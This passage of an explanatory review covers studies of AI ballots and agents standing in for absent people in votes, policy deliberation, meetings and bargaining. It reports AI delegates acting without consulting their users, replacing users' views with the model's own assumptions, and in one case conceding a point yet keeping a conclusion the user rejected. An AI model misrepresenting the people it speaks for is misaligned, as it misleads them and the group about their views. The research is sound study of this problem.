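The largest recovery was up to about half, under equal shares, when AI ballots replaced 94 of the 126 people with low engagement. Recovery was 40% for people with low digital literacy and 25% for those with low trust. The paper describes all three figures as higher than the recovery for random voters, so they may be differences from the random groups' recovery rather than shares of the total loss.

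The effect on which projects won was small. Under equal shares, AI ballots corrected two projects for the group with low engagement and three for each of the others, either by restoring a winner that absence had removed or by removing one that absence had let in. Random groups averaged between 1.3 and 2.4 corrections, so the average advantage was 0.71 of a project. With the five invented projects, the absence of likely non-voters did not change the equal-shares result, so AI ballots had nothing to correct. Under the usual rule, AI ballots did worse for likely non-voters than for random voters in seven of 17 districts.

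Real non-voters could differ a great deal from people who voted and also completed two surveys. About 78% of the voters in the Aarau data leaned left, and two-thirds were in the top two education groups. These three tests also replaced at most half of the voters with AI ballots, whereas AI ballots for everyone in Aarau who did not vote would have outnumbered human ballots by more than seven to one.

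The measure also does not show whether the absent residents got the projects they wanted, because it only compares the result with that of a full turnout.

### Why poor ballots can improve a result

The counting rule partly explains why poor AI ballots can still lead to the same winners. When the team removed a random 80% of voters and added no AI ballots, about 83% of the winners under equal shares stayed the same. Majumdar and colleagues point out that cheap projects need so little support that they win with almost any group of voters.

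Errors can also cancel out. Suppose 100 residents are absent from a yes-or-no vote on a project that 70 of them favour. Each gets an AI ballot with a 60% chance of being right, and errors on different ballots are independent. On average, 42 ballots are correctly cast in favour and 12 mistakenly, so the vote is 54 to 46. The majority is still in favour, but its margin has fallen from 40 votes to 8. In general, if each ballot is right with probability p, the expected margin is the true one multiplied by 2p − 1.

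Chance would reverse the majority about 18% of the time with 100 ballots, but less than 1% of the time with 1,000. Adding ballots does not restore the lost margin. If another 100 residents vote 60 to 40 against the project, it would pass by 20 votes with the absent residents' real votes, fail by 20 with no votes from them, and fail by 12 on average with the AI ballots. The AI ballots bring the count closer to the right result but do not change the outcome.

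Now suppose the model stereotypes these residents as opponents of public spending and casts all 100 of their ballots against the project. The errors are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. If the residents who turned up favoured the project by 60 to 40, it would pass without the AI ballots but lose by 140 to 60 with them, even though both groups wanted it.

A stereotype can distort the vote even when most of the ballots are right. If all 100 ballots are yes votes, 70 are right, which is more than in the first example, but the result is unanimous and no longer shows the 30 opponents. The same flattening occurs when AI personas speak for identity groups.

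Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give a simple model of a shared error. If a person's true position is θ and the AI system's general assumption about people is μ, the stand-in's expected position is

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how much the person has told it. The assumption μ is the same for everyone, so averaging over many people does not remove it. Suppose residents would give a project 8 out of 10 on average, the system assumes 3, and λ is 0.4. Their stand-ins will average 5, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand. Telling the system more takes effort, and in the model people with views close to its assumption don't bother. A resident who pays little attention to local politics may not bother either, and her stand-in will then mostly express the system's assumption. Chen and colleagues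 compare stand-ins with taking part in person, so their analysis does not show whether such a stand-in is better than absence.

The American data suggest that shared errors are common even when individual ballots are fairly accurate. The table shows the lead, in percentage points, of the candidate who was ahead among the survey's human respondents.

| Election | People | GPT-3.5 personas | GPT-4o mini personas |
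|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 17.8 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| 2016 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 8.8 |
| 2020 | 16.0 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

If 84.5% of the ballots were right and errors were equally likely in both directions, each lead would shrink to about 69% of its true size. In 2012 and 2016 the leads grew instead, so the errors must have favoured the leading candidate. The errors never changed who came first, but a bias of this size could change the winner in a closer race.

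There are also hints that the AI ballots in Aarau shared errors. The small model Llama3-8B chose from a limited set of projects, and AI ballots tended to match people's own ballots less closely when those people supported projects that benefit the elderly. If the models regularly overlook that preference, adding more AI ballots will not correct the error.

When errors cancel out across ballots, the group's result improves, but this does not help a resident whose own ballot is wrong. In a yes-or-no vote, a wrong ballot adds a vote against what she wants, while having no ballot leaves the count unchanged. A ballot with a 60% chance of being right is slightly more likely to help her than hurt her, but about 40 of the 100 absent residents would have wrong ballots. Under equal shares, a wrong ballot also slightly reduces everyone else's share, and the difference goes to projects she does not support.

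### Learning from a person's past votes

One way to reduce shared errors is to build each stand-in from that person's past behavior. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row, each among five options. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority with broadly similar tastes and six to a minority. Most of the voting rules they tested give more say to people who lost earlier rounds, so that the minority sometimes gets its way.

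Shah and colleagues tested a program that filled in ballots for voters who missed a round. It estimated from a voter's past votes how much she cared about features such as cost or feasibility, then approved the options that scored high enough. They compared this with full turnout and with leaving absent voters' ballots blank, measuring how unequal people's influence was and how many rounds in a row a voter could go without a result she approved of. Blank ballots generally made both worse. With the stand-ins, both stayed close to their full-turnout levels until people missed more than half of the rounds, when the program had too few past votes to learn from.

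The simulation favours the stand-ins because its voters choose by weighing features, which is how the program models them. Real people may change their minds or care about something nobody recorded. A first-time participant in Aarau would have no past votes.

Absence did not always hurt the minority. Under simple approval voting, in which the option with the most approvals wins, it made results fairer in some rounds because enough of the majority happened to be away. Under two of the other rules, people who missed rounds came back with extra influence because those rules treated them as if they had voted and not got what they wanted. These distortions are a reason to fix the voting rules as well as to add stand-ins.

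### Staying away on purpose

Some people don't vote because they reject the choices on offer or the process itself. Pournaras accepts that non-voters often have legitimate reasons and that staying away can send "a powerful message for democratic change". A town council can see from a 12% turnout that most residents didn't vote, and AI ballots for the other 88% would hide this. The ballots would also record people who had refused to take part in the process as supporting it.

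Majumdar and colleagues reply that AI ballots are meant for people who intend to take part but are held back by low engagement, weak digital skills or a lack of trust. They say the ballots would not be relevant to, or perhaps even wanted by, people who stay away deliberately. They do not propose replacing voters, and they want any use of AI ballots to be temporary and aimed at bringing people back to voting. Shah and colleagues reject the idea that absent voters have consented to whatever the others decide, because illness or an emergency may have kept them away.

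The distinction is sound, but the three profiles do not capture it well. Low digital literacy is the clearest case of a barrier, and a paper ballot or a helper at the library could remove it without anyone guessing the person's views. Low trust is much harder to classify. One resident may distrust online voting and want another way to vote, while another may stay away because she thinks the council will ignore the result. Their survey answers could look the same. The team's measures of trust even included whether people accepted the outcome, which a deliberate non-voter might well reject.

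A town could avoid guessing by giving AI ballots only to people who ask for them, but many disengaged residents would never ask. Giving everyone an AI ballot unless they refuse would reach more of the people who were held back from voting, but deliberate non-voters would have to take part in the process by refusing.

### Proxies that voters choose

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders defend AI proxies that the voter controls. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, they argue that politicians learn very little from elections about what people want, because voters choose a candidate on a few big issues and the winner decides the rest. Ballot measures are more specific but usually allow only yes or no, so a popular idea can fail over its wording. Few people have time to study hundreds of proposals. An AI proxy that knew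 a voter's views could study them for her and advise her, and perhaps later cast votes she has authorised. They also imagine a huge legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote.

Their strongest argument concerns people who are now left out. Turnout is often lower among poorer people, and equal access to proxies could give them a more equal say. They extend the idea to children, animals and future generations, who cannot vote. Without proxies, these groups usually have no say, although nobody could check an animal's or an unborn person's proxy against that individual's own views.

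Schneier and Sanders suggest such a check for voters. The proxy guesses how a person would vote on a new question and asks her whether the guess is right. Her answers show how often the proxy needs to consult her and how far she can trust it. On a ballot like Aarau's, where the AI's picks seldom matched the voter's, it would have to ask often. This works against the original purpose of helping people with little time or interest, though answering a few questions may still be less work than reading about 33 projects.

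Schneier and Sanders also warn that a proxy may misunderstand the voter, favour the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. A company's bias could skew millions of votes in the same direction, because that many proxies might run on the same model. Their most basic worry is that voters may stop forming their own political views, which people do by learning about issues and arguing over them. Someone who leaves this to a proxy may start to accept its account of what she thinks, and then confirm its guesses without having considered the question herself.

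## AI delegates in policy discussions

A delegate in a discussion has to give reasons, answer objections and sometimes concede points, whereas a ballot only records a choice. In two systems from 2026, an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person among other agents, so it starts with more than an identity label. One is Habermolt, a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) developed the other at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*.

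### How Habermolt works

A Habermolt agent chats with its user and saves whatever it considers worth keeping in a memory, a text document that it uses in every discussion. It checks open discussions on a schedule the user sets and joins those for which it judges its memory of her sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting her, and she may not know that the discussion exists. If she sends the agent to a particular discussion, it interviews her on the topic first.

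Low and colleagues instruct the agent to state the user's position in the first sentence of an opinion and her strongest reason in the second, without hedging or presenting both sides. If its memory gives no clear signal, it should write that it has no clear position. It can therefore decline to take a position even after it has joined a discussion.

Agents can also propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares proposals in pairs. A proposal that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, larger majorities count for more. When someone adds a proposal later, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next review it.

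Low and colleagues compared the winning statements from ten Habermolt discussions with statements produced in nine other ways. Two language models judged the statements, and both rated Habermolt's as the most representative. But the judges worked from the memories and opinions that the agents had written. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that repeated the mistake would have scored well.

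### Similar opinions from different users

Opinions written from memory were more alike than those written after a topic interview (average similarity 0.745 against 0.649). In one extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory in a discussion began with "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory the team counts as substantial, but the threshold is only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

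Some users connect their own agents, which probably run on a wider range of models. These agents' opinions were just as alike (0.747), so the cause is unlikely to be the habits of a single model. Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions, with a correlation of +0.15 between a memory's length and an opinion's similarity to the others. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own assumptions about a topic replace the information the agent has about its user. If so, these agents show the same flattening that researchers found in personas of identity groups, even though the agents had talked to the people they represent.

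The interviewed group was small, and users who direct their agent to a topic may have more distinctive views on it. The instruction to open with a clear claim may explain part of the shared phrasing. Many of the 36 users may also have really agreed.

The shared opening matters more if the opinions behind it were also the same. Thirty-six of the 54 agents are a two-thirds majority, so if they all rank the same statement first, it wins whatever the other 18 prefer. That is the right result if the 36 users hold that view. If the view came from the model, it would have been better to leave those 36 agents out, because the other 18 might have passed on something their users believed.

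### Correction by the user

Habermolt relies on users to catch such mistakes. A user can edit an opinion, tell the agent to rewrite it, or withdraw it, and the platform recalculates the group's result. To bring users back, Habermolt sends a weekly email about one thing their agent has done. A language model checks each unreviewed action against the agent's memory of the user, and the email leads with the action most likely to misrepresent her.

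This check can find opinions that contradict the memory, but not mistakes in the memory or facts missing from it. If an agent didn't know about the tenant's broken heating, everything it said for her could still agree with its memory, and there would be no reason for the email to point out the omission.

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. 82% of the opinions never changed. The agents may have made some of the changes to the other 18%, since they can also update opinions during scheduled runs.

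The other 83 people may have made no corrections because they agreed with what their agents wrote, or because they never read it. Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check when the outcome will change nothing, which probably applies to much of what happens on an experimental platform. Higher stakes might lead more people to check, but many tenants don't respond even to an eviction case.

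The few corrections that users explained give some idea of what agents get wrong. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user criticised an opinion and the agent rewrote it. About half followed an email that picked out risky opinions, so the sample is not typical. Users often wanted weaker claims. One, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added missing considerations, and one asked for simpler language. Some of these errors may have arisen because the agents were told not to hedge or present both sides, and so left out the kind of qualification that users then put back.

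Nine of the exchanges ended with a saved revision, and the user gave up in three. One of those three users had objected that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point about history but still concluded in favour of a world government.

A successful correction usually updates the agent's memory and changes what it writes in future, but similar opinions in earlier discussions remain until the user finds and edits each one. This takes more work as the agent joins more discussions. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. Low and colleagues propose asking her, which would show whether the group had heard something she never believed or something she believed at the time.

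### Taking part or sending an agent

Anthis and colleagues tested their "pluralistic agents" with 746 adults in the United States. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities on an AI policy topic. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, video and audio), the priorities were detection tools, public education, penalties and the right to have content removed. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different topic each time.

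In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played invented people. In the second process, an agent represented the participant. It asked the participant how to divide the money, asked two follow-up questions, and then argued for the participant against four agents representing invented people. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews and wrote the budget alone. An AI "Policy Writer" drafted the budget in all three processes.

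The agents had stricter instructions than Habermolt's about speaking in someone's name. They had to present themselves as representatives and could not claim that the person had expressed a view she had not. They could say what they thought she would want, but they could not accept or reject a proposal for her. These rules help listeners distinguish what she said from what the agent guessed, which reduces the risk of false authority. However, an agent could change the position it argued for if it judged that the discussion would have persuaded her.

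Participants rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness between the agent and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

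The 68% does not come from the ten-point scale, which gives

(6.9 − 6.1) / (7.6 − 6.1) = 53%.

It matches participants' answers to a separate questionnaire after each process. The ratings they gave during the processes yield only 40% by the same calculation. Estimates of how much of the experience of taking part an agent can replace therefore depend a good deal on how researchers ask.

Neither this experiment nor the Habermolt study had an unrepresented group. Every participant in the experiment gave their views to an AI system that used those views to shape the budget, so the scores cannot show whether having an agent is better than having no representation. The other speakers were also all AI agents, which may treat a delegate differently from how people would.

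Some participants felt that the interview left them with no real part in the discussion, although others who took part directly struggled to keep up with the AI agents. One participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." The team randomly varied how cooperative the agents were, and people with less cooperative agents were more in favor of being represented. A very cooperative agent can describe someone's views accurately in its first message and abandon them by its third, so an absent person appears to have agreed to a compromise that she might have fought.

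### Unequal influence among agents

Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions without human participants to find out what makes an agent influential. In each, five agents represented simulated people, and the team compared the group's final budget with the one each simulated person wanted. If p is the share a person wants for a priority and g is the share in the group's budget, the similarity score is

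100 − ½ Σ |p − g|,

summed over the four priorities. Suppose someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the score is 80.

Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferred percentages. Speaking later in each round also helped. Arguing analytically rather than appealing to emotion made no significant difference. A parallel experiment with 6,000 discussions, all using Google's Gemini models, measured the size of the effects.

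| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages ten words longer | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Asking for more than the person wants | 2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | 0.44 |

These gains look small, but so was the gain from having an agent at all. In the Gemini experiment, the similarity between a simulated person's preferred budget and the group's averaged 74.99 when that person had an agent and 68.77 in groups on the same topic when they had none, a difference of 6.22 points. If the effects are steady and add up, going from five-word to 100-word messages adds about 3.4 points, and going from the most to the least cooperative setting adds about 3.1. A wordy, stubborn agent would then outperform a terse, obliging one by about as much as having an agent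 helps on average.

An agent's influence also depended on its underlying model. In the main experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. People who can afford a more persuasive model, or who know to ask for long messages, could therefore get more of what they want. In the study with human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, but have not tested this. Low and Duys warn of a similar weakness in Habermolt, where someone could enter several agents or make one argue for a more extreme position.

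The comparison with other groups is the closest either team came to testing whether being represented is better than being absent. It favours being represented, but the people were simulated and their agents had interviewed them. Each of the other groups also had its full five agents, so another agent filled the absent person's place.

In an earlier experiment, agents representing simulated people drafted policies for swarms of AI agents. Each simulated person then looked for the rule they had most wanted. They found it in 90% of their own groups' policies and in 69% of policies from groups where they had no agent. So most of them would have got their rule without an agent, perhaps because they wanted similar things. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action.

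The budget task also shows when a distorted agent would be worse than none. Suppose a group adopts the average of its members' requests. Four members ask on average for 20% of the deepfake budget to go to removal, and an absent woman wants 60%. Without an agent for her, removal gets 20%. A faithful agent would raise this to 28%, and a caricature that asked for 30% would still raise it to 22%. A caricature that asked for nothing would lower it to 16%. In this example, any agent that asks for more than 20% helps her, even if it asks for much less than she wants. An agent that asks for exactly 20% doesn't change the budget, but the others may believe that they have heard her.

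### Approval and accuracy

Participants in the DeepMind experiment generally thought their agents represented them accurately, but their satisfaction doesn't show how accurate the agents were. They preferred direct discussion to being represented, and their ratings of the agent's accuracy explained almost none of that preference. People can also be satisfied with a text that gives others the wrong idea of them.

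In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 people in the United Kingdom write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version from each writer's numerical rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better.

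About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written. On a scale of 0 to 100, they judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident when they read the AI version. Writers generally disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but in a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. The distortion was smaller when the model had a full paragraph from the writer than when it had only a rating or notes, a reason to worry about agents that write from short memories.

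A writer may decide that a clearer paragraph is worth some distortion, so her approval matters. It shows that she is willing to put her name to the text, but it doesn't show that readers will learn what she thinks.

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found a similar gap when 12 people helped to build agents that would represent them on household energy. Each person corrected their agent's description of them, tested the agent on sample questions and refined it. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, but on new questions some agents agreed with their person every time and others almost never did. The agents never chose the neutral option, which people sometimes did. The agents' answers were also much more alike than the people's, which no participant could have noticed because each saw only one agent. With 12 people, the study cannot show how common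 the problem is, but it shows that someone can help to build an agent and still overestimate how well it represents them.

### Asking the person afterwards

Asking a person later what she thinks is a useful check on her agent only if what the agent said has not changed her answer. In the DeepMind experiment, participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent had represented them and 15.4 after direct discussion.

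Part of this movement must be ordinary learning, because participants followed the discussion and read the other agents' arguments and several draft budgets. They moved even further in direct discussion, where no agent spoke for them, so a shift this large can happen without any influence from a person's own agent. Some is probably noise, since Park and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they repeat a survey. No group in the DeepMind experiment simply answered twice, so there is no way to tell how much of the 13.9 points came from noise, good arguments, the pull of the final budget or the agent's version of the person's views.

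Fell saw people move towards their own agents' views. One man opposed automatic control of household appliances until he read his agent's answer and realised that he objected only to control by outsiders. He seems to have learned from the answer. Another participant favoured a tariff partly because it might stop people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out that some households would struggle to change their habits, and the participant then praised it for capturing "everything that I would want". The participant may have been persuaded, or may have liked the more considerate version of themselves.

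A simple formula shows how this affects a check. Let θ be the person's view beforehand and r the view her agent expressed, and suppose she moves a fraction k of the way towards it. Her later view is θ + k(r − θ), so the error that the check finds is

(1 − k)(r − θ).

If she wanted 60% for removal, her agent argued for 40% and k is 0.3, she will later say 54%. The agent was wrong by 20 points but will appear to have been wrong by only 14. If she adopts its position completely, the agent will appear to have made no error. The check can still expose a large mistake, but it is independent of what the agent said only if k is zero. An accurate agent can also look wrong if she has learned from other speakers and moved away from the view it reported.

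Her later view isn't necessarily less her own. People deliberate partly to change their minds, and if she would have accepted the same argument from a stranger, she has no reason to disown the result. The worry is that she might accept a position because it appeared under her name. An interview can influence her even before the agent speaks. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent asked about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but the same parent will lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

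Researchers could measure the agent's influence by randomly varying the position it reports to the person, or by comparing people who read its words with people who don't. More simply, a platform can ask the person for her opinion before showing her the agent's. Habermolt instead emails her the agent's position first and invites her to correct it.

She could also contribute during the discussion. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents that negotiated alone with agents that could consult a user in seven games. Average payouts were 13.7% higher when the user gave information throughout and 7.0% higher when the user gave it only at the start. Payouts did not change when the user was present but contributed nothing. Both policy systems rely mostly on an interview beforehand, so they may miss part of this benefit.

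However, giving people more control does not always improve the result. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. When they could review an AI system's proposals, they often changed or ignored them and went back to the kind of trades people made unaided, which produced less value for the group. The two results are consistent if people help by telling an agent what it doesn't know and do harm by rejecting good offers. A game's payout shows which has happened, but a policy discussion has no such score, so an observer cannot easily tell whether a user was right to overrule her agent.

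## An AI voice for a junior colleague, and bargaining under an AI label

In the policy discussions, AI agents spoke mostly to other AI agents. An AI that speaks for someone in a group of people also has to get the others to listen. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, a study by Soohwan Lee and colleagues, tested this with discussion participants who had reasons not to voice their disagreement.

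### A junior among three seniors

The 96 Korean participants worked in 24 online groups, each with three seniors and one junior chosen at random. A group had 20 minutes to pick a new team leader from three candidates or, in a second task, to pick a contractor. The instructions told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to make a bold choice with visible results, so the junior usually disagreed with all three seniors. Juniors also heard that their pay depended on the seniors' opinion of them, but everyone was paid the same.

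Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In some groups, a language model (GPT-4o) challenged the majority's view with its own arguments after every eight messages. In the others, the junior could also privately message the AI, which reworded the messages and posted them as its own opinion. Only the juniors knew about this channel, so seniors couldn't tell whether an objection came from a colleague.

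| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also rewords private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the AI reworded juniors' messages, their psychological safety, or sense that they could disagree without suffering for it, fell by 1.08 points in the raw averages and by 1.40 points (standard error 0.28) in the team's statistical model. Their sense of influence also fell by 1.24 points, while seniors' ratings hardly changed. When the AI only made its own counterarguments, juniors' psychological safety stayed about the same and their satisfaction with the group's decision rose by 1.17 points. They did not feel reliably more influential, and across the whole experiment the groups chose what the seniors preferred about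 80% of the time. Only about a dozen juniors used each version of the AI, and they answered more than a dozen questions about it, so the smaller effects deserve little weight.

The evidence that rewording increased juniors' participation is thin, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it did. Juniors sent no more messages than before, but they typed 23% more, averaging about 709 characters against 578 without AI. This increase is significant for juniors in the paper's regression table but only for seniors according to the text, and stricter follow-up tests found no significant difference for either group.

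### Why the juniors felt worse

Some juniors had expected their opinion to carry more weight when the AI presented it, but then saw the seniors ignore it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." No junior had a stake in the arguments the AI made up, but a junior whose reworded message was ignored knew that the seniors had dismissed her view, and she could not defend it as her own without giving up her anonymity.

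Using the channel also took effort, because juniors had to follow the discussion, form an opinion and decide what to tell the AI. By the time it spoke, the conversation might have moved on. One junior complained that the AI made an idea sound too formal. Another wondered who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

Rewording can weaken an objection too. In the paper's illustration, a junior writes privately that Candidate 1 seems better suited to a government-run company than a private one. The AI turns this doubt about one candidate into a general remark, telling the group that experienced candidates may fit well in public enterprises, depending on the company, and asking what the others think. The team had designed the AI to ask questions because earlier research suggested that questions provoke more critical thinking than direct counterarguments. But people also lose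 a clear position when they write with AI for other purposes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among people who didn't have one.

The experiment compares an extra AI voice with ordinary participation, because juniors could speak for themselves in every version. It doesn't show that an ignored stand-in is worse than silence. An absent person wouldn't see the others ignore her stand-in, so she would be spared the embarrassment but wouldn't know that she needed to try again.

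The AI's own counterarguments seem to have helped partly because they weren't attributed to anyone. One junior said that the AI's dissent meant they were no longer the only person who stood out. A delegate at the student assembly on campus sustainability had similarly proposed listing missing points instead of inventing characters. An unattributed argument can make it easier for someone to dissent without misrepresenting her, although it may miss the point she would have made.

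### Choosing what the AI says

SecondVoice, the system in *Can You Say This for Me?* (Shen, McMahan and colleagues, 2026), gives the speaker more control. People in the same room wear mixed-reality headsets, which add virtual objects to their view, and they all see Bob, a virtual character seated at the table. Someone who doesn't want to raise a point herself opens a private menu and chooses whether to question, challenge, agree or suggest. She then picks a topic and one of three points that the system proposes. At the next pause, Bob raises his hand and makes the point without naming her. If the others ask him to explain, he offers only a brief clarification, and she can choose a follow-up from another menu.

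Shen and colleagues told everyone in advance that Bob's points came from participants, whereas the Korean seniors had no reason to think that a colleague was behind the AI's words. Sixteen students in four groups tried SecondVoice in one discussion and an anonymous text board in another. Eight of them said they had used Bob for something they did not say aloud, and three said this of the board. Five students had used only Bob in this way and none had used only the board. If the two channels were equally attractive, a split at least this lopsided would occur with probability

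2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625,

which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the 13 main questionnaire items showed a reliable difference either.

In the three sessions with usable records, Bob spoke 13 times, and three of these remarks led to exchanges among several people. When he raised a concern about drinking water in a shipwreck exercise, four participants began working out how much they would need and how to collect it. None of the six posts on the text board had a similar effect. The board differed in other ways too, such as requiring people to type on a virtual keyboard, so the study can't show that the spoken voice caused the difference.

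Users controlled the point but not its exact wording. After a user confirms a suggestion, the system rewords it to fit the conversation, and she hears the result at the same time as everyone else. Bob expanded one man's point into a longer claim, which the man marked as only partly correct. The system recorded his answer but had no way to correct Bob's statement in front of the group. On another occasion, after the group took up a point Bob had made for him, he joined the discussion himself, which an absent person could not do.

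Telling others that people were behind Bob did not guarantee that they would take him seriously. One woman saw the group gradually stop treating Bob as a person and felt uncomfortable that they were dismissing her opinion. She had also refreshed the suggestions several times without finding what she wanted to say. Another participant worried instead that someone else might take the credit for a good idea.

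Neither system caricatured the person. Both started from something the person had written or chosen, yet listeners still sometimes disregarded what the system said. Listeners can therefore give a stand-in too little credit as well as too much, which is false authority. In bargaining, researchers can measure the effect of too little credit in money.

### The cost of an AI label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle on a division, even one that left the third with nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round and lost value every second.

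The screen identified each opponent as "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people, and none knew which label the others saw for them. The team assigned the labels without regard to how anyone played, so a gap in earnings should reflect how others responded to the label. The table covers groups that contained both labels.

| Average result | Players labelled AI | Players labelled Human |
|---|---|---|
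| Earnings per round | £0.725 | £0.879 |
| Rounds in which they joined the final agreement | 83.5% | 88.2% |
| Earnings in those rounds | £0.873 | £0.996 |
| Opening offer from a player labelled Human, in points | 2.39 | 3.33 |
| Opening offer from a player labelled AI, in points | 2.58 | 3.23 |

The opening offers in the table come from players who faced one opponent with each label. An equal split would have given everyone four points.

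Players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. Average earnings are the share of rounds in which a player joins an agreement, P, multiplied by the average payment in those rounds, E. With H for the Human label and A for the AI label, the gap between them is

(P_H − P_A)(E_H + E_A)/2 + (E_H − E_A)(P_H + P_A)/2.

The first term is the cost of joining fewer agreements, about £0.044, and the second is the cost of getting worse terms, about £0.106, or 71% of the total. Even in agreements that all three players accepted, players with the AI label earned an estimated £0.117 less. In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, women earned less mainly because others left them out. Godazgar and colleagues point out that a safeguard that tracks only who takes part in a decision can miss unequal terms.

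A stand-in will often be the only AI among people. In groups with one AI label and two Human labels, the player labelled AI earned £0.659 per round, 25% less than the other two, who averaged £0.882. That gap overstates what the label cost her, because the other two gained from her having it. Someone deciding whether to send an AI should compare its earnings with what she would earn in person against the same opponents. Players in groups where everyone had the Human label earned £0.805, so on this comparison the AI label cost about 18%.

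The team tested whether people treat an AI better when a person stands to lose from its bad deals. They told about half of the groups that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI, and the rest that some players might be AI agents acting independently. The gap was £0.148 with delegation and £0.160 without it. In the team's model, the estimated change was less than one penny, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of £0.084 to an increase of £0.069. Delegation did not clearly narrow the gap, though a modest reduction remains possible. Players learned nothing about the person behind the AI, and a name or a reason for her absence might have made more difference.

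The experiment doesn't show why people offered the AI less. They may have expected it to accept a poor deal, or they may have felt less obliged to be fair to it. A stand-in could avoid the lower offers by hiding that it is an AI, but then the others could not tell a person's own demand from an AI's guess at what she would demand.

Every player in this experiment had a seat, and the team compared two labels for the people in those seats. The 18% is therefore a discount on being represented, not a loss relative to having no seat. Under the game's rules, anyone outside the agreement gets nothing, so even with the discount, an absent person would gain a great deal from a stand-in that bargained as well as she did. This could change if the others needed her consent.

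### The pull of the first number

Low opening offers are also a concern because of anchoring. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), Galinsky and Mussweiler found that the side that made the first offer usually got the better deal. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target or on the worst terms its opponent would accept.

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025) combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants in *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*. Going first brought an average advantage of 0.42 standard deviations, which means that first movers came out ahead in roughly 60% of negotiations, according to IMD's *The start of the deal*. The size of the first offer correlated with the value of the final agreement at 0.62. That correlation alone doesn't prove anchoring, since the seller of a better car both asks for more and gets more. But ambitious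 first offers also led to better agreements than moderate ones. A stand-in that speaks first therefore helps a person only if it asks for enough, because a low first offer pulls the agreement down. Going first isn't always an advantage, since agents in the simulated policy discussions gained by speaking later.

Professional experience offers limited protection against the influence of an irrelevant number. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them set the prosecutor's demand by rolling dice loaded to total three or nine. Their sentences averaged about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine, even though they knew the demand had nothing to do with the case.

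A mediator who knows that an AI guessed a tenant's demand is in a similar position. The seniors in the Korean experiment found it easy to ignore an AI's arguments, but the dice results suggest that a number may be harder to ignore. If both findings apply to stand-ins, listeners could disregard the reasons an AI gives for a person and still let its number influence their bargaining. No experiment described here tested the two effects together.

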